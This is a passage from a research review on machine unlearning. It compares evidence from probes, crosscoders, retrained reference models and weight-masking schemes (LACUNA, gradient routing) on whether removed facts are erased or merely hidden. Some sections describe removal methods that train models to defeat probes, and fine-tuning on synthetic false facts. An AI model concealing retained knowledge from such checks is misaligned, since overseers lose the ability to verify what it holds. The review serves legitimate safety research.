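The model in the last row had never seen the removed class but still reached 77 per cent, because features learned from other pictures are enough to tell an airplane from a cat once someone supplies the labels. Compared with that model, only the random-label method left extra information behind. Without that comparison, all three methods would seem to have failed badly. On another dataset, CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored 85 per cent on the removed class and the original model scored 75 per cent, so a probe there could not measure removal.

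Gao and colleagues also applied the removal methods to the final layer alone. In most cases, accuracy on the removed class fell to zero or near zero, just as it did when the methods could change the whole model, even though all the earlier layers were unchanged. This is good evidence that output tests can't detect hiding. They also propose a method that pushes probe accuracy as low as 31 per cent and count this as better than retraining, but it is over-removal by the standard of a never-exposed model.

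These results don't carry over directly to planted facts. Any good vision model can learn to recognize airplanes from a few labels because the class is visible in the picture, but the name Dora Sloan gives no clue to when she was born. A reference model should therefore do far worse on random facts than on image classes, which leaves much more room to measure what survived.

### Distance from a group of retrained models

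Researchers can probe a model's vectors for one attribute, or compare the whole arrangement of those vectors with that of retrained models. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*, and say they have not tested it on language models.

Two models trained separately may use different coordinates for the same information, so comparing their vectors number by number means little. Yong and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relationships between inputs instead. If X holds one model's vectors for n images, XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of how similar each pair of images looks to that model. With Y for the other model,

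CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

where the numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The value is 1 when the tables match apart from scale.

Ten models retrained without the class, using different seeds, mostly had pairwise similarities between 0.78 and 0.84 on pictures of that class. The original model's average similarity to them was 0.58. None of the seven removal methods raised this similarity above 0.63, although five reduced accuracy on the class to zero. Retraining all ten models took less than one GPU hour, so this comparison takes little compute at small scale.

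The SCRUB results indicate that a model can lose information and still differ from one that never had it. A probe recovered the removed class 46.0 per cent of the time from the SCRUB model and 45.1 per cent from a retrained one, which suggests almost perfect removal. But the SCRUB model's similarity score was only 0.52, lower than the original model's. SCRUB also shifted the average vector for the other classes in a very different direction from retraining. The cosine between the two shifts was −0.28, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, while another retrained model scored 0.54.

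A large distance from the retrained models is weak evidence of residual knowledge. Yong and colleagues trained the treated models further on five images of the removed class. Models treated with SSD, which had a similarity of 0.60 to the retrained models, regained 90 per cent accuracy after 25 to 35 passes, while the retrained models that reached that accuracy took 44 to 48. Models treated with Amnesiac were much further from the retrained models, with a similarity of 0.09, and did not regain that accuracy in any of three attempts.

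The two studies also show why a probe score should be compared with a baseline from the same experiment. Both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but trained their models and probes differently, and the never-exposed baseline was 77 per cent in one and 45 per cent in the other. A score of 70 per cent would therefore count as success in the first study but failure in the second.

### Conflicting evidence from language models

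Evidence from language models is thinner and less consistent. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's vectors for the same text before and after removal. The vectors barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers, except for a slightly larger shift in Chinese, and the difference grew sharply only near the output. The paper concludes that removal leaves the knowledge largely intact. That may be right, but the similarity alone doesn't show it, because learning a few facts might also change the early layers very little. In that case, a model that never saw those facts would look just as similar to the model before removal.

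*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for RMU. It uses an internal readout meant to show whether a model recognises something that it doesn't reveal in its output. In a model trained to hide its knowledge behind a password, the readout scored 0.93, compared with about 0.30 for items unfamiliar to the model. After RMU removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.39, compared with 0.35 for unfamiliar items. When RMU targeted only cyber security, the score for that subject fell to 0.34, while the biology score fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and the chemistry score from 0.76 to 0.51.

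The paper calls this erasure, which seems too strong. In Deeb and Roger's tests, retraining on other facts brought back most of the pretraining knowledge that RMU had removed. Reisizadeh and colleagues also used their trained matrices to recover hazardous biology knowledge from an RMU model, though earlier linear probes had made RMU look successful. RMU's random push on the vectors may only scramble the signal that the readout and the linear probes rely on. When a probe fails, we learn only that this kind of probe can't read the information.

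A removal method can also train a model to defeat probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose one such method, PARS, which trains against matrices at several layers. On TOFU it had the lowest forgetting score, 13.0 against 26.7 for the exposed model, although the paper's introduction describes this as perfect forgetting. After brief retraining the score rose to 20.4, the same as for NPO. On a membership test, PARS scored −104.6, against −1.8 for the exposed model and between −3 and −7 for the other methods. The paper gives no reference score, but a value that extreme would probably make the model easy to distinguish from one never trained on the authors. Any probe used to judge such a method should differ from those used in its training.

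### How long representations outlast behaviour

Ordinary training can also suppress an answer long before it changes the representation. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar with six ways of expanding each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three expansions. But for orders of magnitude more steps, they could still interpret those expansions in a text, and their vectors still represented all six as equivalent.

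The time until the output changed was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time until the representation changed was proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate a third as high, the output takes three times as long to change and the representation nine times as long. Luo and colleagues explain the difference by attributing the loss of the representation to random noise, which moves the weights a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, whereas a consistent push moves them in proportion to the number of steps.

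They saw something similar in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model largely stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. It recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before then, but relearned it much less easily afterward.

Grammar rules and languages are very different from single facts, and Luo and colleagues weren't trying to remove anything. Still, their result means the continued-training control needs the same probes as the treated model, because enough ordinary training could wipe out a representation by itself. Two removal runs with different learning rates may also differ inside the model even if their outputs have changed by the same amount.

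### One set of features for several models

Probes only find attributes that the experimenter thought to look for. A crosscoder searches more broadly, by learning one set of features that describes the activations of several models at once. A feature here is a direction in the vectors that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns or religious text. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, set out the method. All the models read the same text. If x_c is the vector from model c, the crosscoder computes

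f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

The first line combines the vectors from all the models into one list of feature strengths, f, with negative values set to zero. The second reconstructs each model's vector from that list, using a separate matrix D_c for each model. Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping most features at zero for any given token.

Column i of D_c, written d_i^c, is the vector that feature i adds in model c. If the column is long in one model and short in another, the feature matters mainly to the first. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

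R_i = ‖d_i^after‖ / (‖d_i^exposed‖ + ‖d_i^after‖)

Suppose a feature's vector is (3, 4) in the exposed model and (0.6, 0.8) after removal. The lengths are 5 and 1, so R is 1/(5 + 1), or about 0.17, and the feature belongs mostly to the exposed model. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models.

With four models, the pattern of lengths says more than any single ratio. The lengths below are invented.

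| Pre-insertion checkpoint | Exposed model | Model after removal | Never-exposed reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Planted information that removal deleted |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | Planted information that survived |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Something learned from the ordinary data |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | A side effect of removal, such as refusing |

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that an ordinary crosscoder almost never makes a feature's vector exactly zero in one model, so a low length ratio doesn't prove that the feature is absent. The paper's alternative reserves some features for each model and forces their vectors to zero in the other. The ratio also ignores direction. For example, the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) give a ratio of 0.5. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) suggests following the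 vector itself through successive training tasks, which would reveal such a rotation.

### Features through pretraining

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to track how three models with about 1 billion weights each learned grammar during pretraining: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and compared them two or three at a time. Early features tended to detect fragments of words, such as the ending "-ists". Later features detected more general categories, such as plural nouns for people and, by the end, prepositions.

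They also measured whether the model used a feature, because a feature with a long vector may still go unused. They estimated how much setting the feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. One feature that responded to "man" had a share of 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. A feature for a planted fact might also lose nearly all its importance and then regain it, so a single checkpoint taken soon after removal isn't enough to show that the feature is gone.

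### Side effects and small changes

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to look for damage caused by knowledge removal, not for residual knowledge. They used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each, they trained a crosscoder on the model before and after removal, using 200 million tokens of general text. Another language model then described the features that had changed and grouped them by subject.

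MNEME was used to predict which MMLU subjects' scores would drop, without running MMLU. Its accuracy was 96, 98 and 92 per cent on the three models, compared with 47 per cent for random choice. The paper reports only accuracy for this experiment, so it isn't clear how often MNEME predicted a drop that didn't occur. Still, the result suggests that removal leaves broad traces that a crosscoder can find in text unrelated to the forget set.

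One planted fact would leave a much smaller trace. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain why an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and nearly all of each vector reflects what both models share. Because only a limited number of features can be active at once, the crosscoder uses them for the shared part.

Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two models. If a and b are vectors from the base and fine-tuned models,

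L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (D_tuned − D_base) z‖²

where z contains only features set aside for differences, which make up 80 per cent of the total. The training data also includes answers that each model wrote to general prompts. Both models read all the answers, and this brings out whatever fine-tuning changed.

They tested the crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models, including two Llama models trained on synthetic documents that stated false facts. For each model, they strengthened or weakened the three features most specific to it and observed the effect on its output. The crosscoder reliably found features that controlled the new behaviour, which other crosscoders failed to do. A simpler method that examines activation differences directly did equally well.

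None of these experiments involved removal, and the features were broader than the facts. The feature for a false claim about abortion responded most strongly to words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout", so it seems to represent the topic. A model could therefore keep that feature after losing the false claim. To find a trace of the claim itself, an experimenter would need a control model trained on documents that make a different claim about the same topic.

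### The missing experiment

No published study seems to combine planted facts, pretraining checkpoints, removal and a never-exposed reference with either of these tools. Several come close.

| Study | Language models? | Planted facts? | Targeted removal? | Never-exposed reference? | Checkpoints through pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
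| Kassem and colleagues (Delta-Crosscoder) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kassem and colleagues (MNEME) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yong and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers could run most of the missing experiment on the Hubble models without new pretraining. One of the timing models received its planted texts in the second quarter of training, so its checkpoint at step 12,000 can serve as the pre-insertion checkpoint, and later checkpoints show how the representation fades during ordinary training. The standard model of the same size can serve as the reference if the experimenter removes all the biographies.

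Birth month suits the probe because it is random, so the name gives no clue, and each month applies to about a twelfth of the people. With 400 people in the test group, guessing would average 8.3 per cent with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even 12 per cent would be good evidence of surviving information. Before attempting removal, the experimenter should confirm that the probe works on the exposed model. If it doesn't, the experiment needs new biographies with more copies or more varied wording.

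A crosscoder for the same models would need training text that mentions the planted people. Their names would appear rarely or never in two hundred million tokens of web text, and such sparse planting is unlikely to change how the model processes unrelated text in the way that narrow fine-tuning does. The training text should also mention held-out people in the same sentences, so that a feature for biographies in general isn't mistaken for one about particular people. Setting a suspected feature to zero should then make the planted birth months less probable without affecting the retained facts.

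Running a recovery test on the same facts afterwards would give the most useful result. If the facts that a probe can still detect are the ones that return after retraining, the probe could replace the slower recovery test. The image experiments give some reason to doubt this. A probe could still identify the removed class 75 per cent of the time in the Amnesiac models, compared with 45 per cent in the retrained model, but retraining never brought the class back.

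## Planting facts in known parameters

Probes and recovery tests can show that information about a fact has survived in a model, but not which weights hold it. Knowing when the model learned the fact doesn't identify those weights either, because the same training steps also changed the weights in response to other text. The difference between two checkpoints is the sum of all these changes, so it doesn't show which part came from the fact.

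Checking whether a removal method changed the right weights therefore requires knowing which weights those are. An attribution method could estimate how much each weight contributes to an answer, but using those estimates would be circular. Some removal methods choose which weights to edit from gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If the attribution estimates also came from gradients, such a method would look precise even when the gradients identified the wrong weights.

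Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, put new information into a small set of weights chosen in advance, then tested whether attribution methods could find those weights. Boglioni and colleagues use the same principle in LACUNA to test removal methods.

### Gradient masking with ten weights

Imagine a model with only ten weights and a planted fact that may change only weights 2 and 7. The model uses all ten weights to predict the text. The training program computes the gradient for all ten as usual, then multiplies it by a mask, which is 1 for weights 2 and 7 and 0 for the others. The update for weight i is

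wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ · gᵢ

where g is the gradient, m the mask and η the learning rate, here 0.1. The last column of the table shows how far an imaginary removal method later moves each weight.

| Weight | Gradient | Mask | Change during planting | Size of change during removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.05 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
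| 5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.06 | 0.025 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |

The fact is now in weights 2 and 7, in the sense that learning it changed only those two weights. The model still needs the other eight to turn those changes into an answer. If the model also trains on ordinary text, that training may adjust the other eight in response to the new values of weights 2 and 7, so a little information about the fact could spread to them indirectly.

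### The LACUNA models

Boglioni and colleagues wrote profiles of 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the maskable weights. These six sets of weights don't overlap, so together they cover 30 per cent of the maskable weights.

They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of profiles and ordinary text. The program masked each example's gradient before summing them, so one training step could combine different groups with ordinary text. The profiles to be forgotten and those to be kept ended up in different weights.

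Masking made learning harder. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, neither model memorised the profiles well enough to be useful. With 5 per cent, both did, though they memorised less than models trained without masks.

### Localization precision

Localization precision measures how well a removal method's changes to the weights pick out those in the mask. Each weight gets a score, such as the size of its change during removal. An experimenter could set a threshold and count every weight above it as a target of the method. A low threshold catches most of the masked weights but also many others, while a high one misses some of both. The ROC curve plots the share of masked weights caught against the share of other weights caught, for every possible threshold. Localization precision is the area under this curve, which equals

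AUC = P(s_in > s_out) + ½ · P(s_in = s_out)

where s_in is the score of a randomly chosen masked weight and s_out that of a randomly chosen weight outside the mask. A value of 1 means that every masked weight outscores every other weight, and 0.5 is what random changes would give.

The toy model has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs to compare. Weight 2 moved further than six of the eight weights outside the mask, and weight 7 moved further than five, so the precision is 11/16, or about 0.69.

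Boglioni and colleagues also used scores that measure whether removal reversed the change made during planting. Other scores compare each weight's change with its change when the same method ran on a control model without the planted knowledge in those weights. For each method, they reported whichever score gave the highest precision.

### Results for email addresses

The researchers tested three published methods and one of their own. SimNPO can change weights anywhere in the model. MemFlex uses gradients to find the parts of the model where the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept differ, and edits only those parts. AlphaEdit changes matrices in a few early and middle layers, with a correction meant to preserve other facts. The researchers' own method, OracleGrad, uses gradient difference but is given the forget mask, which marks where the facts to be forgotten were planted,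 and can change only the weights in that mask.

The table shows results for email addresses in the model with 1 billion weights. The middle columns give the share of tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Details to forget | Details to keep | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
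| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses but barely targeted the masked weights, which stored them. Even with the scoring rule that gave SimNPO its best result, a masked weight scored higher than an unmasked one in only about 51.5 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 per cent.

The perfect scores for details to keep are weak evidence of selective forgetting, because Boglioni and colleagues always used different kinds of detail for forgetting and keeping. A method could suppress email addresses in general without lowering its score. They chose this design because some methods performed poorly when both sets contained the same kind of detail.

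To test whether the email addresses would come back, Boglioni and colleagues trained each treated model on details it had memorised about other invented people, who belonged to neither set. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked an address at least once in 200 attempts. Many leaked after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. They take this as evidence that precise changes erase knowledge, while imprecise ones only hide it.

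### Does precision explain the difference?

OracleGrad's high precision is partly built in. It can't change any weight outside the mask, so even random changes inside the mask would score well on size. If a method changes a share p of the masked weights and no others, its precision on that score is

AUC = (1 + p) / 2

A precision of 0.915 would mean that it changed about 83 per cent of the masked weights. By the same formula, a method that reversed only the most important tenth of the masked weights would score 0.55. This is a weakness in the measure, because the planted details may not depend on most of the tens of millions of weights in the mask.

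Random masks are also unusually hard to detect. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is the activation of input j multiplied by an error signal for output i. Neither factor depends directly on whether that weight was free to change during planting. A masked weight would therefore be hard to distinguish from its neighbours with a gradient-based method, even one that could find whole neurons that store a fact. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the profiles about equally well. They chose scattered weights because this required no assumptions about a model's architecture. Repeating the removal tests with whole neurons would show how much of the low precision comes from the scattering.

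The link between precision and resurfacing is weaker still. For email addresses, OracleGrad had removed more than SimNPO before the resurfacing test, which could explain why fewer came back. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO left only 1.7 and 0.9 per cent of the tokens in the smaller model and resisted resurfacing as well as OracleGrad did, even though its precision was only about 0.515. MemFlex had a precision of 0.500 and leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. So a method can resist resurfacing without changing the right weights.

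Resistance in the larger model may also come from damage to its general knowledge. SimNPO lowered the model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of detail, whereas OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. This difference is a good reason to find out where to edit, even if precise edits turn out not to prevent resurfacing.

Two controls would help separate these explanations: gradient difference without a mask, and gradient difference restricted to a wrong set of weights of the same size. If the wrong mask limited resurfacing equally well, the benefit would come from editing few weights rather than from editing the right ones.

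A model may store natural facts quite differently from facts planted in a random 5 per cent of its parameters. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models rely on different sets of parameters for the same fact in different tasks, so a natural fact may have no single location. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) repeated 100 passages 128 times each while training small models on children's stories. An attribution method found neurons whose removal erased passages of random tokens with little other damage, but removal was less effective and did more harm when the passages were ordinary stories. The researchers think a model memorises natural text using much of the same machinery it uses for language in general. An invented email address or licence number is closer to a random string than to a story, so it may be an easy case for removal.

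Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that models may not store memories in well-defined places, in which case no removal method could find them precisely. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data should confine memorisation to chosen parameters from the start.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. During training, they multiply the gradients flowing back through chosen parts of a model by masks, which are numbers, usually 0 or 1, that depend on the text. LACUNA uses masks to create an answer key, while Cloud and colleagues use them so that they can later delete a region of the model, and the rest of the model has to work without it.

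One method for language models is to add extra neurons, train the model from scratch while directing learning from unwanted text towards those neurons, and then delete them. Training briefly on wanted text afterwards repairs some of the damage caused by the deletion.

The method doesn't require labeling every unwanted text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues let the word "California" change only the weights feeding one number in a model's internal vectors. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they hadn't routed those words. They call this absorption. Once part of the model contains features for a subject, the model also uses them for related text and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

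Deletion can still do a lot of harm to a model's performance on ordinary text. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, researchers routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair and some retraining on two biology documents, the increases fell to 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web text, so the lasting effect was mainly on biology.

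### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) sets aside a small group of removable weights in every layer and treats three kinds of training text differently.

| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | All | Removable weights only |
| Labelled for keeping | All except the removable weights | All except the removable weights |
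| Unlabelled | All | All |

The training in the second row teaches the model to work without the removable weights, which the experimenter sets to zero after training. The original routing method masked gradients during the backward pass, which also changed the gradients that reached earlier layers. Selective Gradient Masking computes every gradient normally, then blocks the unwanted updates.

In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses unwanted text.

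They measured leakage by asking how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to read to do as well on Spanish as the treated one. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model read 144 million Spanish tokens without any restriction on which weights they could change. After deletion, it did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

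965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

For models of this size, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

The gradients suggest why so little leaked. When Shilov and colleagues ran Spanish text through a trained model without masking, the removable weights received much stronger updates, relative to their size, than from English text, as absorption predicts.

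### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. Biology articles, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens, stood in for hazardous knowledge. The researchers compared their method with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

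The table expresses losses as compute penalties. A penalty of 5 per cent means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5 per cent less training compute. The last column shows how many steps of retraining on a mixture of biology and other text it took to bring the biology loss back to an ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
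|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU | – | – | – | 50 |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter. It also removed some general knowledge. The filtered models gained general knowledge because their training used the same compute on fewer subjects.

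The masked model took 350 steps to relearn biology and the RMU model took 50, but the two methods started from very different models. RMU had to remove biology from a model that had learned it normally. The masked model had a compute penalty of 85 per cent on biology even before its removable weights were deleted, so it had never learned the subject well. In a planting experiment, it would fail the check that the exposed model knows the facts. Its slow relearning is better evidence that masking can prevent learning than that deletion removes established knowledge.

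A looser version set aside more weights and let biology text change some shared weights. It learned biology better, with a penalty of 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after. The relearning figures in the table are for the stricter version. Repeating the relearning test on the looser version would be more informative.

Shilov and colleagues also checked whether the masked model resisted retraining only because masking had made it weaker in general. They compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same loss on general knowledge. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, although its biology loss fell faster at first. Some of the biology was apparently easier to recover than you would expect from the total number of steps.

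### Larger models and smaller units

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion weights. They used a separate removable module for each subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. With complete labels, deleting modules gave results close to filtering at every size they tried, though they trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

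Routing worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. In models with 800 million weights and only half of the training data labelled, the routed model's loss on removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for the filtered model. The routed model was still far from ignorant of those subjects, though some of its performance came from general language skills that help with any subject. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive later training to follow instructions. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to models with up to 32 billion weights, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than facts.

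These modules cover whole subjects, but a planting experiment may need to delete one person's biography. Strict routing works poorly for this. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues updated only one set of neurons on repeated passages and only a second, general set on all other text. The model predicted new text worse than an ordinary model did, partly because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse, because the two sets had come to depend on each other.

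Their alternative gives each passage its own neurons, active only when the model reads that passage, alongside shared neurons that learn from all the text. Details found in one passage tend to be stored in its own neurons, where other text rarely changes them, while knowledge common to many passages builds up in the shared neurons.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, applied this to about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a model with 1 billion weights. Each article activates 500 shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 pool neurons. To remove an article, the experimenter prevents the model from using that article's 100 pool neurons and substitutes those of the most similar article.

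The researchers compared the result with a model retrained without the target articles. Both lost facts that appeared only in those articles but kept facts that other articles contained or that a model could infer. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged shared facts about as fast as unique ones.

For planted facts, this would provide something close to a reference model that never saw them, without a second training run. However, if an invented event appears in fifteen documents and each has its own label, the shared neurons may learn the event and retain it after the experimenter switches off the neurons selected by all fifteen labels. Giving all the documents about one event the same label should avoid this.

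## Checking whether planted facts behave like knowledge from ordinary pretraining

A removal method that works on planted facts may still fail on what a model learned from ordinary web text. The fictional authors in TOFU differ from that knowledge because GPT-4 made them up and because models learn about them in a short fine-tuning stage at the end of training. These two differences call for different changes to the experiment, though researchers often treat them as one. Experimenters need to write different facts if the planted ones are easy to remove because they are invented, but they can keep the same facts and insert them earlier if late fine-tuning is responsible.

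Deeb and Roger found that retraining brought back most of the pretraining knowledge they had tried to remove, but not the Random Birthdays. In a comment on Roger's LessWrong post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), a reader asked whether this was because the birthdays were random or because the model learned them in fine-tuning, and whether they would be harder to remove if they were spread through the pretraining data. Roger thought that both differences probably mattered but guessed that fine-tuning explained most of the result, because models can memorise phone numbers and other random strings from a few appearances in pretraining. Roger knew of no experiment that made exactly this comparison.

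### Four combinations

Three papers have since compared removing pretraining knowledge with removing fine-tuned knowledge. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) used text alone. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) used models that take both images and text. The table shows which combinations these and earlier experiments cover.

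| | Learned in pretraining | Learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real facts | Historical dates, WMDP and RWKU questions, celebrities, landmarks | Wikidata facts that the model already knew from pretraining |
| Invented facts | Hubble biographies, LACUNA profiles, biographies in small GPT-2 models, facts in an artificial language | TOFU authors, Random Birthdays, fictitious faces and landmarks |

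Chew et al. and Kawakami et al. compare real facts from pretraining with invented facts from fine-tuning, so both the type of fact and the training differ. Borisiuk et al. use only real facts and vary only the training.

Invented facts learned in pretraining are the most informative combination and the least studied. They differ from TOFU's fictitious authors only in when the model learned them, and from ordinary knowledge only in being invented. Some of the existing experiments are a poor guide to ordinary models, because LACUNA confines its profiles to chosen weights and Iofinova and Alistarh train only on artificial facts. None of the studies of this combination appears to have taught the same facts to a second model by fine-tuning.

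Hubble weakly supports Roger's guess. In Hubble, NPO left almost all of the planted biographies in place, while on TOFU it brought a Llama model close to its reference. But the Hubble models had trained on each biography 256 times, so repetition could also explain the difference.

### Real facts with and without fine-tuning

Borisiuk and colleagues built DUET (DUAL in an earlier version), a set of 28,600 questions and answers from Wikidata, a public database. They kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B could already answer approximately correctly. They left one copy of the model as Meta released it and fine-tuned another on all 28,600 facts using LoRA, which trains only added weights. They then tried to remove 5 per cent of the 9,600 facts about cities from both copies, choosing either the rarest or the most popular facts by Wikipedia link count.

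The table gives their results for NPO, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct.

| Facts to remove | Model | Accuracy on those facts | Accuracy on other city facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Pretrained only | 58.4% → 34.9% | 83.9% → 74.5% |
| Rare | Also fine-tuned | 77.3% → 52.1% | 86.2% → 82.8% |
| Popular | Pretrained only | 91.5% → 79.3% | 83.9% → 82.3% |
| Popular | Also fine-tuned | 86.2% → 27.6% | 86.2% → 68.3% |

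With rare facts, the two models lost about the same amount of the target knowledge, but the fine-tuned one kept more of the rest. With popular facts, the fine-tuned model lost 59 percentage points on the target facts and 18 on facts it should have kept, while the other model lost 12 and 2. Borisiuk and colleagues report that fine-tuning improves retention by 10 to 50 per cent, but for popular facts the fine-tuned model retained less. This is partly because both models had the same learning rate, which evidently affected the fine-tuned model much more strongly.

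They also report that the pretrained model relearned popular facts during removal, citing a rise in its word overlap with the correct answers from 0.77 to 0.92. Relearning seems unlikely, since the model's judged accuracy fell in the same run. Its answers may instead have become closer in wording to the short reference answers.

The fine-tuned model had already learned every fact in pretraining, so the experiment measures how extra fine-tuning affects facts the model has already learned. It can't show how a model treats facts learned only at the end of training.

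LoRA may matter as much as the stage of training. When Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, NPO left word overlap on the city facts at 0.997, compared with 0.364 with LoRA at the same learning rate. On questions from several subjects, the fully fine-tuned models collapsed, with overlap between 0 and 0.14. Full fine-tuning therefore made removal erratic rather than consistently harder, and it didn't reproduce the smooth forgetting seen with LoRA. If facts planted with a LoRA adapter are easy to remove, that result may reflect the adapter more than fine-tuning in general.

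### Real and fictitious faces and landmarks

Chew and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison of real and invented knowledge. They paired real faces with fictitious ones, and real landmarks with fictitious ones with invented locations and completion dates. They used LoRA fine-tuning to teach the fictitious sets, each containing 40 people or places, to two image-and-text models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

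They ran NPO on all four sets with identical settings. In both models, performance on the fictitious faces and landmarks collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight removal methods, because some methods removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model.

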